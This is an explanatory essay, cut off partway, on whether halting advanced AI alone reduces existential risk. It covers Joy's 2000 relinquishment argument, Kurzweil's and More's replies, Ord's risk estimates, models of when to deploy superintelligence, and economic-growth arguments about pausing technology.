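# Halting advanced AI while other powerful technologies continue: what it would achieve and whether a global pause is feasible

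## The question and where it came from

Some researchers think that several technologies could kill most or all of humanity. These include advanced artificial intelligence, engineered pathogens and, more speculatively, machines that build copies of themselves out of the matter around them. People who take these dangers seriously disagree about what to do. Governments could halt AI development alone, temporarily or permanently, while other research continues. They could halt several dangerous technologies together. Or they could halt none and try to speed up protective technologies and slow harmful ones so that the protection arrives first, a policy its advocates call differential technological development.

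A common objection to halting only AI is that biotechnology would remain dangerous, and the world would have given up whatever help advanced AI might have offered against those dangers. Much of this objection goes back to an argument in 2000 about a far broader halt, covering three technologies, of which AI seemed the most distant.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. An office could have one such system do the bookkeeping this week and negotiate a lease the next. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work. A chess program on a phone is already far better than the best human players, but only at chess. The philosopher Nick Bostrom does not define either term precisely in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), because his argument does not depend on where the line between them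 falls.

Halts also differ in whether they have a planned end. A pause is meant to end at a set date or when certain conditions hold, as when a town closes a beach until the water tests clean. A ban, such as a law against lead in house paint, has no set end. A proposal can have features of both. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI under a treaty of unlimited duration, but, as Bostrom points out, they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

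### Joy's case for giving up three technologies

In April 2000, *Wired* magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. It expanded a short talk he had given the previous October to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Joy wrote about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, and he counted machines more intelligent than people as part of robotics. The nanotechnology that worried him was molecular nanotechnology, proposed machines that would build objects atom by atom, possibly including copies of themselves.

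In *Technology and Humanity Reach Crossroads*, Joy expected genetic manipulation to prevent and cure many diseases, and atomic-scale manufacturing to cut the price of goods as steeply as the price of transistors had fallen in thirty years. But he also feared these fields for two reasons. The first was self-replication. Someone has to make each gun and carry it to where it does harm, whereas an engineered plague or a self-copying machine multiplies after release, so the harm from one accident or malicious act can grow without further effort.

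Joy's other ground was that the new technologies would be easier to access. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons had "often required large-scale activities", such as uranium processing, or specialised knowledge and facilities that few people had. The new technologies were more likely to be small, portable and usable by small groups. If a weapon requires no rare material or large plant, knowledge is the only barrier left for a group that wants to build it. Joy wrote in 2000 of "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals", which later became the epigraph to the article *Nanotechnology And Mass Destruction*.

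A government can keep people from building a nuclear bomb by guarding uranium, but where knowledge is the only barrier, it has to restrict the knowledge. Joy therefore proposed relinquishment, in which humanity would hold back the technologies it judged too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He rejected defences because he thought nobody could build adequate shields in time. Plans to stop only AI now face the objection that people could still engineer a plague without it. Joy's proposal avoided this objection because it called for restraint in all three fields at once.

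### The replies of Kurzweil and More

By his own account, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil helped bring these dangers to Joy's attention. In *Promise + Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed with Joy that the dangerous self-replicating technologies were feasible, and reported that he often ended up defending him against sceptics who doubted this. He thought engineered pathogens were close, self-replicating nanomachines were at least one decade away and probably more than two, and machines to rival human intelligence would come last. AI has since advanced much faster than molecular nanotechnology, which helps to explain why people now argue about halting AI by itself.

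Kurzweil disagreed with Joy about what he called the "granularity" of relinquishment. People could give up all modern technology, as Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, demanded; they could give up whole fields; or they could give up only particular dangerous designs within a field. Kurzweil thought only the last option was both feasible and desirable.

He objected to giving up whole fields because it would mean telling people with cancer and other devastating diseases that research on bioengineered treatments was over, since somebody might one day misuse it. He also thought the policy would fail. He saw nanotechnology as the result of a long trend towards miniaturisation, pursued by many separate projects with different aims, so there was no central effort to shut down. He argued that a firm or nation that dropped out would commit "economic suicide", and that prohibition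 would drive the work underground, beyond ethics and regulation, and leave the expertise to the least responsible practitioners, including terrorists.

Kurzweil was willing to give up quite specific kinds of technology. The Foresight Institute, which the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler founded with Christine Peterson, had proposed a guideline that nanotechnologists not build physical things able to replicate in a natural environment. Another proposal would forbid self-replicating machines that carry their own copying instructions. In Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", each machine would have to fetch the code for copying itself from a secure central server, whose operators could stop the copying by withholding the code. Biotechnology can't use this arrangement because living organisms carry their own DNA, so Kurzweil thought nanotechnology could be made safer than biotechnology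 in this one respect.

Kurzweil offered the computer virus as evidence that defence could keep up with the dangers that remained. People had feared that self-replicating software would wreck computer networks, but he estimated, without giving a calculation, that antivirus defences had held the damage to much less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers and communications. Software viruses do not usually kill anyone, and Kurzweil thought that this strengthened his case. Because the stakes are low, he argued, more people release viruses and the response stays relaxed, whereas a lethal replicator would provoke a far more intense response. But antivirus defences developed through a long series of infections from which the victims recovered. If a pathogen could kill a large part of humanity, even an intense response may come too late if it begins after the first release.

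The philosopher Max More had answered Joy some months earlier, and more harshly, in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). The institute was a think tank for transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. More called relinquishment unworkable and unethical. He argued that six billion people would not agree to forgo technologies that promised them massive benefits and military power. States had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect, so he saw no way to stop every company, government and hidden group from working on technologies that are much easier to hide. He rated the chances of a global relinquishment as "practically zero".

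More argued that partial relinquishment would be worse than none, because conscientious people would comply while hateful and ambitious people carried on. In his words, "unilateral relinquishment means unilateral disarmament". He raised the same objection even to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment, which he thought useful among developers willing to accept it, because less careful or less benevolent developers would refuse. He concluded that open societies should speed up, so that they would hold the most advanced knowledge when an attack or an accident came from elsewhere.

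In the ethical half of his reply, More compared Joy's reasoning with Pascal's wager, in which belief in God is the best bet because it requires little sacrifice and disbelief risks an infinite loss. Such an argument works only if the precaution requires little sacrifice. More denied that this was true of relinquishment, because billions of people suffer and die from disease and ageing that the relinquished technologies might have relieved. He also went much further than Kurzweil, saying that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, he would not necessarily choose it, because he found "mere survival" inadequate beside the growth of knowledge and the surpassing of human limits. Few governments would accept that ranking of values, but the argument about disease does not depend on it.

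### Whether a halted technology would arrive anyway

Kurzweil and More both assumed that someone would develop these technologies whatever more cautious people decided. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) turned a long-run version of that assumption into an explicit hypothesis, the technological completion conjecture. He proposed that if scientific and technological work does "not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". On this view, funding decisions can change when a capability arrives but not whether it does, because researchers will reach a neglected capability by some indirect route, or general advances in instruments and understanding will make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg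 illustrates the pattern with the mechanical programmable calculator that Charles Babbage conceived in the 1820s. Engineers had built most of it by 1991.

A plan to halt AI alone would let work continue in biology, chemistry, physics and most of computing. Scientific effort would not have ceased, so the conjecture's condition would be met. If Bostrom's mechanism is right, progress in those neighbouring fields would keep making AI easier to develop, and a ban would become harder to maintain with every decade.

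Bostrom did not claim that the conjecture must be true, and he described two ways it could fail. A capability might be physically possible but unachievable with any amount of effort, or a technology might be achievable but never developed, even though other research continues. A ban on superintelligence that held forever would be an example of the second, so citing the conjecture as proof that a permanent ban must fail assumes the point in dispute. The mechanism behind the conjecture is still evidence that such a ban would not last.

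The conjecture has much less force against a pause, because it contains no dates and is therefore compatible with a delay of thirty years. It is also compatible with a world in which people obtain a capability and never use it. Bostrom adds that the results may depend on the order in which technologies come, and Sandberg gives this point a good deal of weight. He finds no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages, and argues that the opposite order would have prevented the massive pandemics in the New World. Sandberg still takes the conjecture seriously as a warning. Nuclear weapons happen to require rare substances and expensive plants, but nothing guaranteed in advance that a chain reaction could not start from household ingredients. Some future technology may be that easy to make. He considers this danger a good reason for coordinated attempts to stop the conjecture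 from coming true, which is close to what Joy wanted, though Sandberg doubts that bans alone would succeed.

### Three objections that often run together

Someone who asks "Why stop AI, when other technologies are just as dangerous?" could be raising any of at least three objections, and answering one may not answer the others.

The remaining-risk objection is that the world would still be in danger after AI had stopped. In Bostrom's current version, a civilisation that forgoes superintelligence stays exposed to an ongoing existential risk, which will probably rise as other powerful technologies emerge. He compares it to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient runs a small chance of dying each day. This is a state risk, which accumulates for as long as one stays in a vulnerable condition. The operation carries a transition risk, which is met once, in passing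 from one condition to another. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* (step risk is Bostrom's older name for transition risk) explains that a state risk is a reason to leave the dangerous condition soon, while a transition risk creates no general presumption for hurry or for delay. Comparing the size of the two risks for AI requires calculation. Taken alone, the remaining-risk objection shows only that halting AI would not be enough to make the world safe, and halting could still reduce the total danger.

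The lost-protection objection is stronger, and it needs more premises. Other dangers must remain, advanced AI must be able to reduce them, and the reduction must be worth the danger that AI brings. Bostrom suggests that an aligned superintelligence, one that reliably acts on human interests, could help to avoid wars and counter new bioweapons. More had made a similar case for advanced technology in general, although he thought genetic engineering an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI. Kurzweil, in a magazine article that the Foresight Institute excerpted, warned that broad relinquishment would distract people from building defences, and called the matter "a race". Joy rejected the premise that more technology would help. In a later talk, which the Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy on steering the future to lower risk* quotes, he argued that a very small number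 of people could abuse unlimited power and that the rest "can't fight at a million-to-one disadvantage". Kurzweil and Joy disagreed about whether defence can keep pace with attack, and both relied on little more than analogies.

The entanglement objection is that nobody can halt one technology by itself, because each depends on the others. Kurzweil made this point by quoting Kaczynski, who had argued that medicine cannot progress without chemistry, physics, computer science and a rich technological economy behind them. Kurzweil rejected Kaczynski's conclusion but agreed that the benefits and risks of technology are "deeply entangled". He cannot have thought the entanglement complete, or his own fine-grained relinquishment would have been impossible too. Sandberg's account of how technologies depend on one another suggests why entanglement comes in degrees. A computer needs switching components,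 but relays, vacuum tubes and transistors can all do the job, so losing one need not mean losing computers. How much medicine or materials science would lose if AI were halted likewise depends on whether less advanced tools could do the work. Entanglement can also count in favour of a halt, because if AI speeds up dangerous biotechnology, stopping AI slows both and reduces the remaining risk.

Whether a worldwide halt is feasible is a separate question from all three objections. Governments might easily arrange a halt that adds little safety, or fail to agree on one they badly need. The two issues are easy to confuse, as More's essay shows. His charge of unilateral disarmament applies only if a global halt has failed and the wrong people have kept the technology, though it sounds like the lost-protection objection. If everyone complied, no hostile group would have advanced AI either, and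 the world would have lost AI's help against plagues, wars and other dangers that can arise without AI.

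## How much danger remains when only AI is halted

The strength of the remaining-risk objection depends on how large the other dangers are. Forecasters usually estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put that probability at about 1 in 6 over the following hundred years. AI was the largest single contributor, at about 1 in 10. Stephen McAleese collects Ord's estimates for the other causes in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022).

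| Cause | Ord's estimate for the century | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| AI that does not act on human interests | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen dangers of human making | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other dangers of human making | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
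| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |

If the danger from AI is independent of all other dangers, the chance of surviving everything is the chance of surviving AI multiplied by the chance of surviving the rest. Ord's total implies a 5/6 chance of surviving everything, and his figure for AI implies a 9/10 chance of surviving AI. Dividing the first by the second gives a 92.6 per cent chance of surviving everything except AI, which leaves a risk of about 7.4 per cent. Combining his separate estimates for the other dangers gives a slightly higher risk, nearly 9 per cent, because the estimates are round numbers. More than half of that risk comes from unforeseen and miscellaneous dangers, and most of the rest comes from engineered pandemics.

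Other estimates differ greatly from Ord's and from one another. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for specialists in the various dangers and for "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist gave human extinction by 2100 a 6 per cent chance and the median superforecaster gave it 1 per cent. For a global catastrophe, which need not kill everyone, the medians were 20 and 9 per cent. The organisers had hoped that discussion and prize money would bring the two groups' estimates closer together, but as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts, they did not converge.

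The tournament's participants disagreed widely about the risk of extinction caused by AI. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* calculates that their estimates ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37 per cent at the 95th. The survey itself covered 59 people before a 2026 summit on existential security, and their median estimate for extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent. A reader objects in another comment that people who doubt these dangers seldom attend such summits.

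For a newer exercise, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to assume that AI would progress rapidly by 2030. Under that assumption, the median expert gave a 10 per cent chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 and a 15 per cent chance of one from any cause. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, so these numbers are not comparable with Ord's, though the proportions are similar. Repeating the division leaves about 5.6 per cent without AI. This result is rough because the two medians may belong to different people, but the institute also reports that its experts attributed about two-thirds of the total to AI.

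### Why remaining risk does not make a halt pointless

On Ord's figures, removing AI would cut the risk of existential catastrophe this century by more than half, from 16.7 per cent to 7.4 per cent. The remaining risk is no reason to forgo that reduction.

Halting AI would be pointless only if it raised the other risks by at least as much as it removed. On Ord's figures, they would have to more than double, from 7.4 per cent to 16.7 per cent. This could happen if advanced AI would otherwise have prevented a large share of engineered plagues and wars, which is the lost-protection objection. We can't settle this by subtracting the AI risk from Ord's total, because he was forecasting the century as he expected it to go, including whatever AI it brought. His 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics presumably already reflects some of AI's help or harm.

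The objection is stronger over very long periods. If the risk stayed at 7.4 per cent a century, humanity would have a 46 per cent chance of lasting ten centuries and about a 0.05 per cent chance of lasting a hundred. A civilisation that never reduced its other dangers would almost certainly perish, whether it built AI or banned it for ever. Over a pause, the risk at the same rate is much smaller, about 0.8 per cent in ten years and 2.3 per cent in thirty.

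A paper by the philosopher David Thorstad gives the objection some further support. According to Riley Harris's *Summary* (2023), Thorstad argues that efforts to prevent such a catastrophe are worth more in a world that is already fairly safe. If the risk of destruction stays at 0.1 per cent a year, a civilisation can expect to last about a thousand years, so removing a one-off 10 per cent chance of destruction adds about a hundred years on average. If the risk stays at 1 per cent a year, the civilisation can expect to last only about a century, and removing the same one-off chance adds about ten years. High remaining risk therefore makes a halt less valuable, though not worthless.

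### When waiting pays

Halting AI before eventually deploying it leaves the world exposed to wars and plagues for longer, but may make the AI safer. A simple model from 2021 shows how to compare these risks. It assumes that people can build a superintelligence whenever they choose, and that humanity reaches a permanently good outcome if the system is aligned and goes extinct if it is not. The only aim is to make the good outcome as likely as possible.

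Let *d* be the background hazard, the yearly probability of an existential catastrophe from all causes other than the AI whose deployment is in question. Let S(t) be the chance that humanity survives until time t without deploying, and P(t) the chance that deployment at time t succeeds. The overall chance of a good outcome is

W(t) = S(t) × P(t).

Waiting lowers S, because the background hazard continues. If the hazard is constant, S(t) = e^(−dt). Waiting also raises P if safety research is making progress. Since S falls at the rate dS, the rate of change of W is W′ = S(P′ − dP). Waiting therefore increases W as long as P′/P, the proportional growth rate of the chance of success, is greater than the background hazard rate d. The best time to deploy is when the two rates are equal.

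The gain has to be proportional because humanity can only benefit from a successful deployment if it survives until then. One extra percentage point is worth more when the chance of success is low. Going from 50 to 51 per cent improves the chance by 2 per cent, while going from 90 to 91 per cent improves it by only 1.1 per cent.

To get a number out of the rule, suppose that the deployment risk R = 1 − P falls exponentially at a rate k. Then P′ = kR, and the best moment satisfies kR/(1 − R) = d. Solving for R gives the largest deployment risk that anyone should accept:

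R = d/(k + d).

If safety research removes about a tenth of the remaining risk each year and the background hazard is 0.1 per cent a year, the acceptable risk is about 1 per cent. Starting from a deployment risk of 10 per cent, it would take about 23 years to get there. If the background hazard is 1 per cent a year, the acceptable risk is about 9 per cent, and the wait from 10 per cent is only a year. If research removes only 1 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the acceptable risk is 9 per cent even under the lower hazard, because waiting reduces the risk so slowly.

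Ord's estimate of 7.4 per cent a century is about 0.08 per cent a year, close to the lower of these hazards. A hazard of 1 per cent a year would add up to 63 per cent over a century, well beyond the estimates of non-AI risk above. But a state that fears destruction in a nuclear war might put the yearly danger to itself near 1 per cent. It could then rationally deploy advanced AI at a risk of 9 per cent, even though humanity as a whole should wait until the risk falls to 1 per cent.

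Because of this difference, publishing a real improvement in safety can increase the total danger. Suppose that deployment carries a 12 per cent risk, and a research group publishes a safety technique that lowers it to 8. The frightened government would have waited at 12 per cent but goes ahead at 8, exposing everyone on Earth to a risk that further waiting could have made much smaller.

People who argue about a pause usually have a fixed period in mind, so this example uses a ten-year delay. If deployment today carries a 10 per cent risk, the chance of success is 90 per cent. With a background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has a 99 per cent chance of surviving the decade. The delay improves the overall chance of success if 0.99 times the later chance of success exceeds 0.9, so the deployment risk has to fall below about 9.1 per cent, which is an easy target. With a background hazard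 of 1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving the decade is only 90.5 per cent, and the deployment risk has to fall below about 0.5 per cent.

| | Background hazard 0.1% a year | Background hazard 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable deployment risk, if it falls 10% a year | about 1% | about 9% |
| Chance of surviving a ten-year delay | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| Deployment risk needed for that delay to pay, starting from 10% | below 9.1% | below 0.5% |
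| Longest delay that could ever pay, starting from 10% | about 105 years | about 10.5 years |

The last row assumes that the delay makes deployment perfectly safe. Even then, waiting can raise the chance of success only from 90 to 100 per cent, and the background hazard eventually cancels that gain. If research instead removed a tenth of the risk each year, ten years would reduce the deployment risk to 3.7 per cent. The overall chance of a good outcome would rise from 90 to about 95 per cent under the lower hazard and fall to about 87 per cent under the higher one.

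The model covers only the final outcome. It leaves out deaths from ordinary diseases during the delay, whereas Bostrom's 2026 model includes the life expectancy of people now alive.

### Whether the other dangers accumulate or arrive

McAleese makes a similar comparison using a different method, and he pays more attention to the kinds of danger that make up the background risk. He first estimates how likely a superintelligence built in 2022, the year of his essay, would be to cause an existential catastrophe. Ord's 10 per cent is too low for this purpose because Ord allowed for serious safety efforts later in the century. McAleese thinks the risk might be 90 per cent or more with no safety work at all, but he settles on 50 per cent because researchers had done a limited amount.

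He then guesses that each year of safety research lowers this risk by about one percentage point, in effect assuming that the problem would take about fifty years to solve. In his view, researchers may solve the easy problems first and then slow down, but their numbers are growing, and their work becomes more relevant as they learn which methods the first superintelligence will use. He has no evidence about how these effects combine, and treats a constant rate as a reasonable average.

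McAleese puts the state risks on the other side of the comparison: nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, natural pandemics and natural disasters such as asteroid strikes. On Ord's figures, these total only about 0.003 per cent a year. A one-year delay would therefore remove about 300 times as much danger as it added, and McAleese concludes that a delay of a thousand years would be acceptable if state risks were the only concern.

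Engineered pandemics and the other new technologies are a much larger problem. McAleese treats them as transition risks and combines Ord's estimates for them into a total risk of about 8 per cent for the century. An aligned superintelligence might help humanity get through them safely. If it came first, humanity would face only the danger from AI, instead of having to survive several other dangerous technologies as well. This is a reason to build it sooner, but doing so would leave less time for safety research, and McAleese thinks that loss could cancel the benefit.

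Whether a delay reduces the total risk depends on how dangerous AI is at the start. The worst case for a delay is that the entire 8 per cent falls between the early date and the late one. In that case, if AI's initial risk is 50 per cent, waiting reduces the total risk once AI's risk has dropped below about 46 per cent, which takes less than five years at McAleese's pace. If the initial risk is 10 per cent, it has to drop to about 2 per cent. If the initial risk is 5 per cent, waiting cannot reduce the total, because even a perfectly safe AI would not offset the 8 per cent incurred while waiting.

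Spread evenly over the century, the same 8 per cent comes to about 0.09 per cent a year, roughly a tenth of the yearly improvement that McAleese expects from safety research. That favours delay, but by much less than his comparison with state risks does. He argues that his guesses need only be within the right order of magnitude, because existential risks differ from one another by several orders of magnitude. He is right when the yearly improvement is 300 times the yearly risk, but when it is only about eleven times, a tenfold error in the assumed pace of research would remove nearly all of the advantage.

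McAleese accounts for this in his conclusions. He thinks an extra year of delaying AI probably reduces total risk even if nobody can slow the other technologies, because AI is probably more dangerous than any of them. He does not extend this claim to delays of hundreds of years. If safety research brings diminishing returns, the yearly reduction in AI risk will eventually be smaller than the yearly chance that someone develops, say, self-replicating nanotechnology. He would prefer to slow all the dangerous technologies together and fund protective research, but recognises that this would be hard to coordinate.

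### The argument from economic growth

The calculations so far model a delay to one technology. A related argument in economics, sometimes cited against pausing AI, concerns the speed of technology as a whole. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a world whose yearly hazard depends only on its level of technology. A given level may include both dangerous abilities, such as engineering pathogens, and protective ones, such as detecting new diseases early. The cumulative risk X is the sum of the hazard over all future time, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−X).

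In this world, moving faster is safer because civilisation has to pass through every level of technology. Moving twice as fast through a dangerous stretch halves the time spent there and so halves the accumulated risk. If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any steady speed, and a temporary acceleration does no harm. If it does fall towards zero, acceleration brings the safe period closer. Stopping for ever at any level with a positive hazard makes catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear stand-offs of the twentieth century again, and if this were repeated enough times, a stand-off would presumably end in catastrophe.

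So far this gives no reason to expect a safer future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner provide one by adding a planner who can give up some consumption for safety. Let A be the level of technology, measured by the consumption it makes possible, and x the fraction of that consumption people enjoy. Consumption is C = Ax, and the hazard is proportional to A^α x^β. The exponent α is positive, so better technology is more dangerous if policy stays the same. Substituting x = C/A makes the hazard proportional to A^(α−β) C^β. Because β is greater than α, the hazard falls if society holds its consumption steady and puts all further growth into safety.

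The planner chooses x by weighing a little more consumption against a little less danger. In a poor society, extra consumption is so valuable that the planner accepts every risky technology that raises it. As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less relative to their lives, so they give up a growing share of potential consumption for safety. The hazard therefore rises at first and later falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve and have used it to describe pollution that gets worse in early industrialisation and improves once people can afford to clean it up.

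In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ, the parameter for how quickly the value of extra consumption declines, is greater than 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics. They set today's hazard at 0.1 per cent a year, a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern, and let it begin to fall in about 25 years. The simulated chance of survival is about 65 per cent. Suddenly advancing all technology by ten years would add about 0.7 of a percentage point. This is a fairly small gain for skipping a decade of danger, and much less than the ten points that McAleese's guess implies for a decade of safety research, though the two figures come from very different models.

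The December 2025 version of the paper concludes that the lowest-risk growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, uses this conclusion to argue against pausing technology, because a pause "merely increases exposure time". This argument has two flaws when applied to an AI pause.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say in the 2024 version that their main result covers only a "perfectly balanced acceleration", in which all technologies speed up together. In their example of an unbalanced one, safety tools improve on a fixed timetable while dangerous technology accelerates. If the dangerous technology grows as the square root of time, the cumulative risk is finite and humanity has about a 14 per cent chance of lasting indefinitely. If it grows as time to the power of 1.5, the chance is zero. Halting AI while vaccines and disease monitoring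 continue to improve would create the opposite imbalance, and could well reduce risk.

The other problem is that building a superintelligence is largely a transition risk, a danger that comes from developing a technology instead of from having it. In their January 2025 conference slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact" as an example. They find that speed has an ambiguous effect on such risks. If each experiment is equally dangerous whenever it takes place, doing the same experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk. If experiments are more dangerous when many happen at once, speed directly adds to the risk, though a stronger policy response could offset this. If all the danger lies in development, stopping altogether is safest, because the dangerous experiments never happen. In the December 2025 version, they restore the case for some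 growth by noting that the world also faces state risk, which comes from having technologies, but that is a case for growth in general.

An AI halt is compatible with the model, whose safety policies include bans on risky methods of production. A rich society that refuses to build superintelligence could be doing exactly what Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect rich societies to do. They say their argument is not a case against regulating dangerous technologies, and they recommend well-targeted safety measures that do little to slow general progress. An AI halt is certainly targeted, but it would do little to slow progress only if growth can continue without advanced AI, and people who expect AI to become the main source of growth will doubt that.

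A commenter quoted in a discussion of an early draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objects to the mechanism on the grounds that states build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however much their citizens consume. If so, wealth will not make them stop. Harris reports a similar objection from Thorstad, that the argument ties existential risk to consumption when the worst dangers plausibly come from advances in technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their 2024 model answers Thorstad's objection because technology raises the hazard directly in it. The model addresses rivalry less well, because a single planner still chooses the safety policy for everyone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn their result.

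Another objection, from a commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, is that if the world is fairly safe now and danger will peak very high when AGI arrives, rushing toward that peak may be a mistake, and people would do better to lower it by putting a larger share of resources into safety. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), point out that this kind of model describes an economy "with humans still in charge". Rich people may be willing to pay for their own safety, but this protects them only while they control the spending.

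### What the estimates take for granted

The 2021 model and McAleese's comparison both assume that a successful superintelligence would end all other existential risks. McAleese treats this as true almost by definition, because a superintelligence would be powerful enough to remove the dangers and an aligned one would not be a danger itself. He also expects the first aligned system to prevent harm from any later misaligned one. These are strong assumptions about a technology that nobody has built, and they may make delay look more harmful than it is.

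If AI would remove only part of the background hazard, delaying it for a year adds only that part to the total risk. For example, if AI would remove half of a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, d in the timing rule becomes 0.05 per cent. If research removes a tenth of the deployment risk each year, the acceptable deployment risk then drops from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. If AI would leave the other dangers as they are, the background hazard is no reason to hurry. AI could probably protect people from some dangers more than others, since developing a vaccine and preventing a war are very different tasks.

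The 2021 model also includes no way to become safe without superintelligence. As long as the background hazard stays above some fixed level, catastrophe is eventually certain, so under the model's assumptions it is always better to deploy AI at some point than to ban it permanently, however dangerous the AI is. A permanent ban might be better if improved vaccines, treaties and disease monitoring could keep pushing the hazard towards zero without superintelligence.

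A halt could itself change the background hazard, and the d that matters is the hazard during the halt. AI might make biological weapons easier to build well before any superintelligence is available to defend against them, in which case a halt would lower d. For example, if the hazard were 1 per cent a year with AI development and 0.5 per cent without it, a ten-year delay would reduce total risk as long as it cut the deployment risk from 10 per cent to below about 5.4 per cent. If the hazard stayed at 1 per cent during the halt, the deployment risk would have to fall below about 0.5 per cent. But enforcing a halt could raise d by provoking conflict between major powers. McAleese does not discuss enforcement, but he warns that war would make cooperation on AI harder and might encourage reckless development.

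The hazard is also unlikely to stay constant. If engineered pathogens become much easier to make in twenty years, a ten-year pause might be worthwhile but a thirty-year pause might not. The timing rule still works when the hazard changes, but someone applying it has to look further ahead than the next year. A brief crisis may make a short delay look bad even though a longer delay, lasting until safety research has made a large advance, would be worthwhile.

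All these calculations also depend on safety research continuing during the halt. In the formula for acceptable risk, a research pace of k = 0 gives an acceptable risk of 100 per cent, because people who learn nothing while they wait face other dangers and then the same deployment risk. A slow pace is nearly as bad. With k at 1 per cent a year, ten years of research reduce a deployment risk of 10 per cent to 9.05 per cent, just below the 9.1 per cent needed to justify the delay under the lower hazard. McAleese notes that many alignment experiments need AI models to work on, and that research becomes more relevant as the eventual methods become clear. A halt that allowed research on existing systems might preserve much of this work, but little would survive if funding and staff disappeared along with the development of new systems.

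It is also unclear how well anyone can estimate the remaining danger. The long survival of humanity and other mammals gives some evidence about natural dangers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, cited by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, used such records to put the chance of human extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000 a year. No comparable record exists for engineered plagues or for technologies that nobody has invented. For these, researchers rely on expert surveys, forecasting contests, simple models and fault trees, which break a disaster down into the failures that would lead to it. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* finds benefits and limitations in each method.

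Ord asked readers to treat his numbers as showing only the right order of magnitude. Under the timing model, a tenfold difference in the hazard can determine whether a ten-year delay is easy or nearly impossible to justify. But the estimates above, if they are wrong, mostly overstate the hazard and so understate the case for delay. The tournament's medians for extinction from all causes, including AI, correspond to about 0.08 per cent a year for the specialists and 0.013 per cent for the superforecasters. At either rate, reducing a 10 per cent deployment risk by less than one percentage point would be enough to justify a ten-year delay.

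Forecasters whose estimates of the hazard differ sixfold would therefore give similar advice about such a delay, if they agreed on the initial danger from AI. The advice depends much more on how much safer, if at all, ten years of research would make deployment. There is very little evidence on that, and McAleese describes his estimate of one point a year as very uncertain.

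## How AI and other powerful technologies speed each other up

Halting AI would probably change how fast biotechnology and nanotechnology develop, although the estimates of remaining risk assume it would not. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses the term "technology coupling" for when developing one technology reliably tends to lead to another, either because the first is a necessary step towards the second or because the second is an obvious use of the first. Anyone who wants to promote or stop one coupled technology therefore has to consider the other as well.

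One of Bostrom's examples is whole brain emulation, in which researchers would scan a particular person's brain in fine detail and run a model of it on a computer. They would first have to learn a great deal about how brains process information. They might know enough to build neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods, long before they could copy a whole brain. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom expected emulation research to "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI" before it succeeded.

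Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, explains why Bostrom considers AI based on a partial copy of the brain the most dangerous of the main routes to AGI. Such an AI would be messier than a system designed from scratch, and so harder to align, and it would lack the compassion and other human values that a complete copy would inherit. A government that funded brain emulation because it seemed safe could therefore end up with a partial copy instead.

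### AI before nanotechnology, or after

If people will eventually develop several dangerous technologies, the order may matter. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), by the physicist Michael Nielsen, quotes a 2002 paper in which Bostrom argued for getting superintelligence early. Bostrom wrote that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway. He also argued that superintelligence would greatly speed up progress in nanotechnology, which would shorten the vulnerable period between the first dangerous self-copying machines and adequate defences against them. He expected nanotechnology to do little to make superintelligence safer if it came first.

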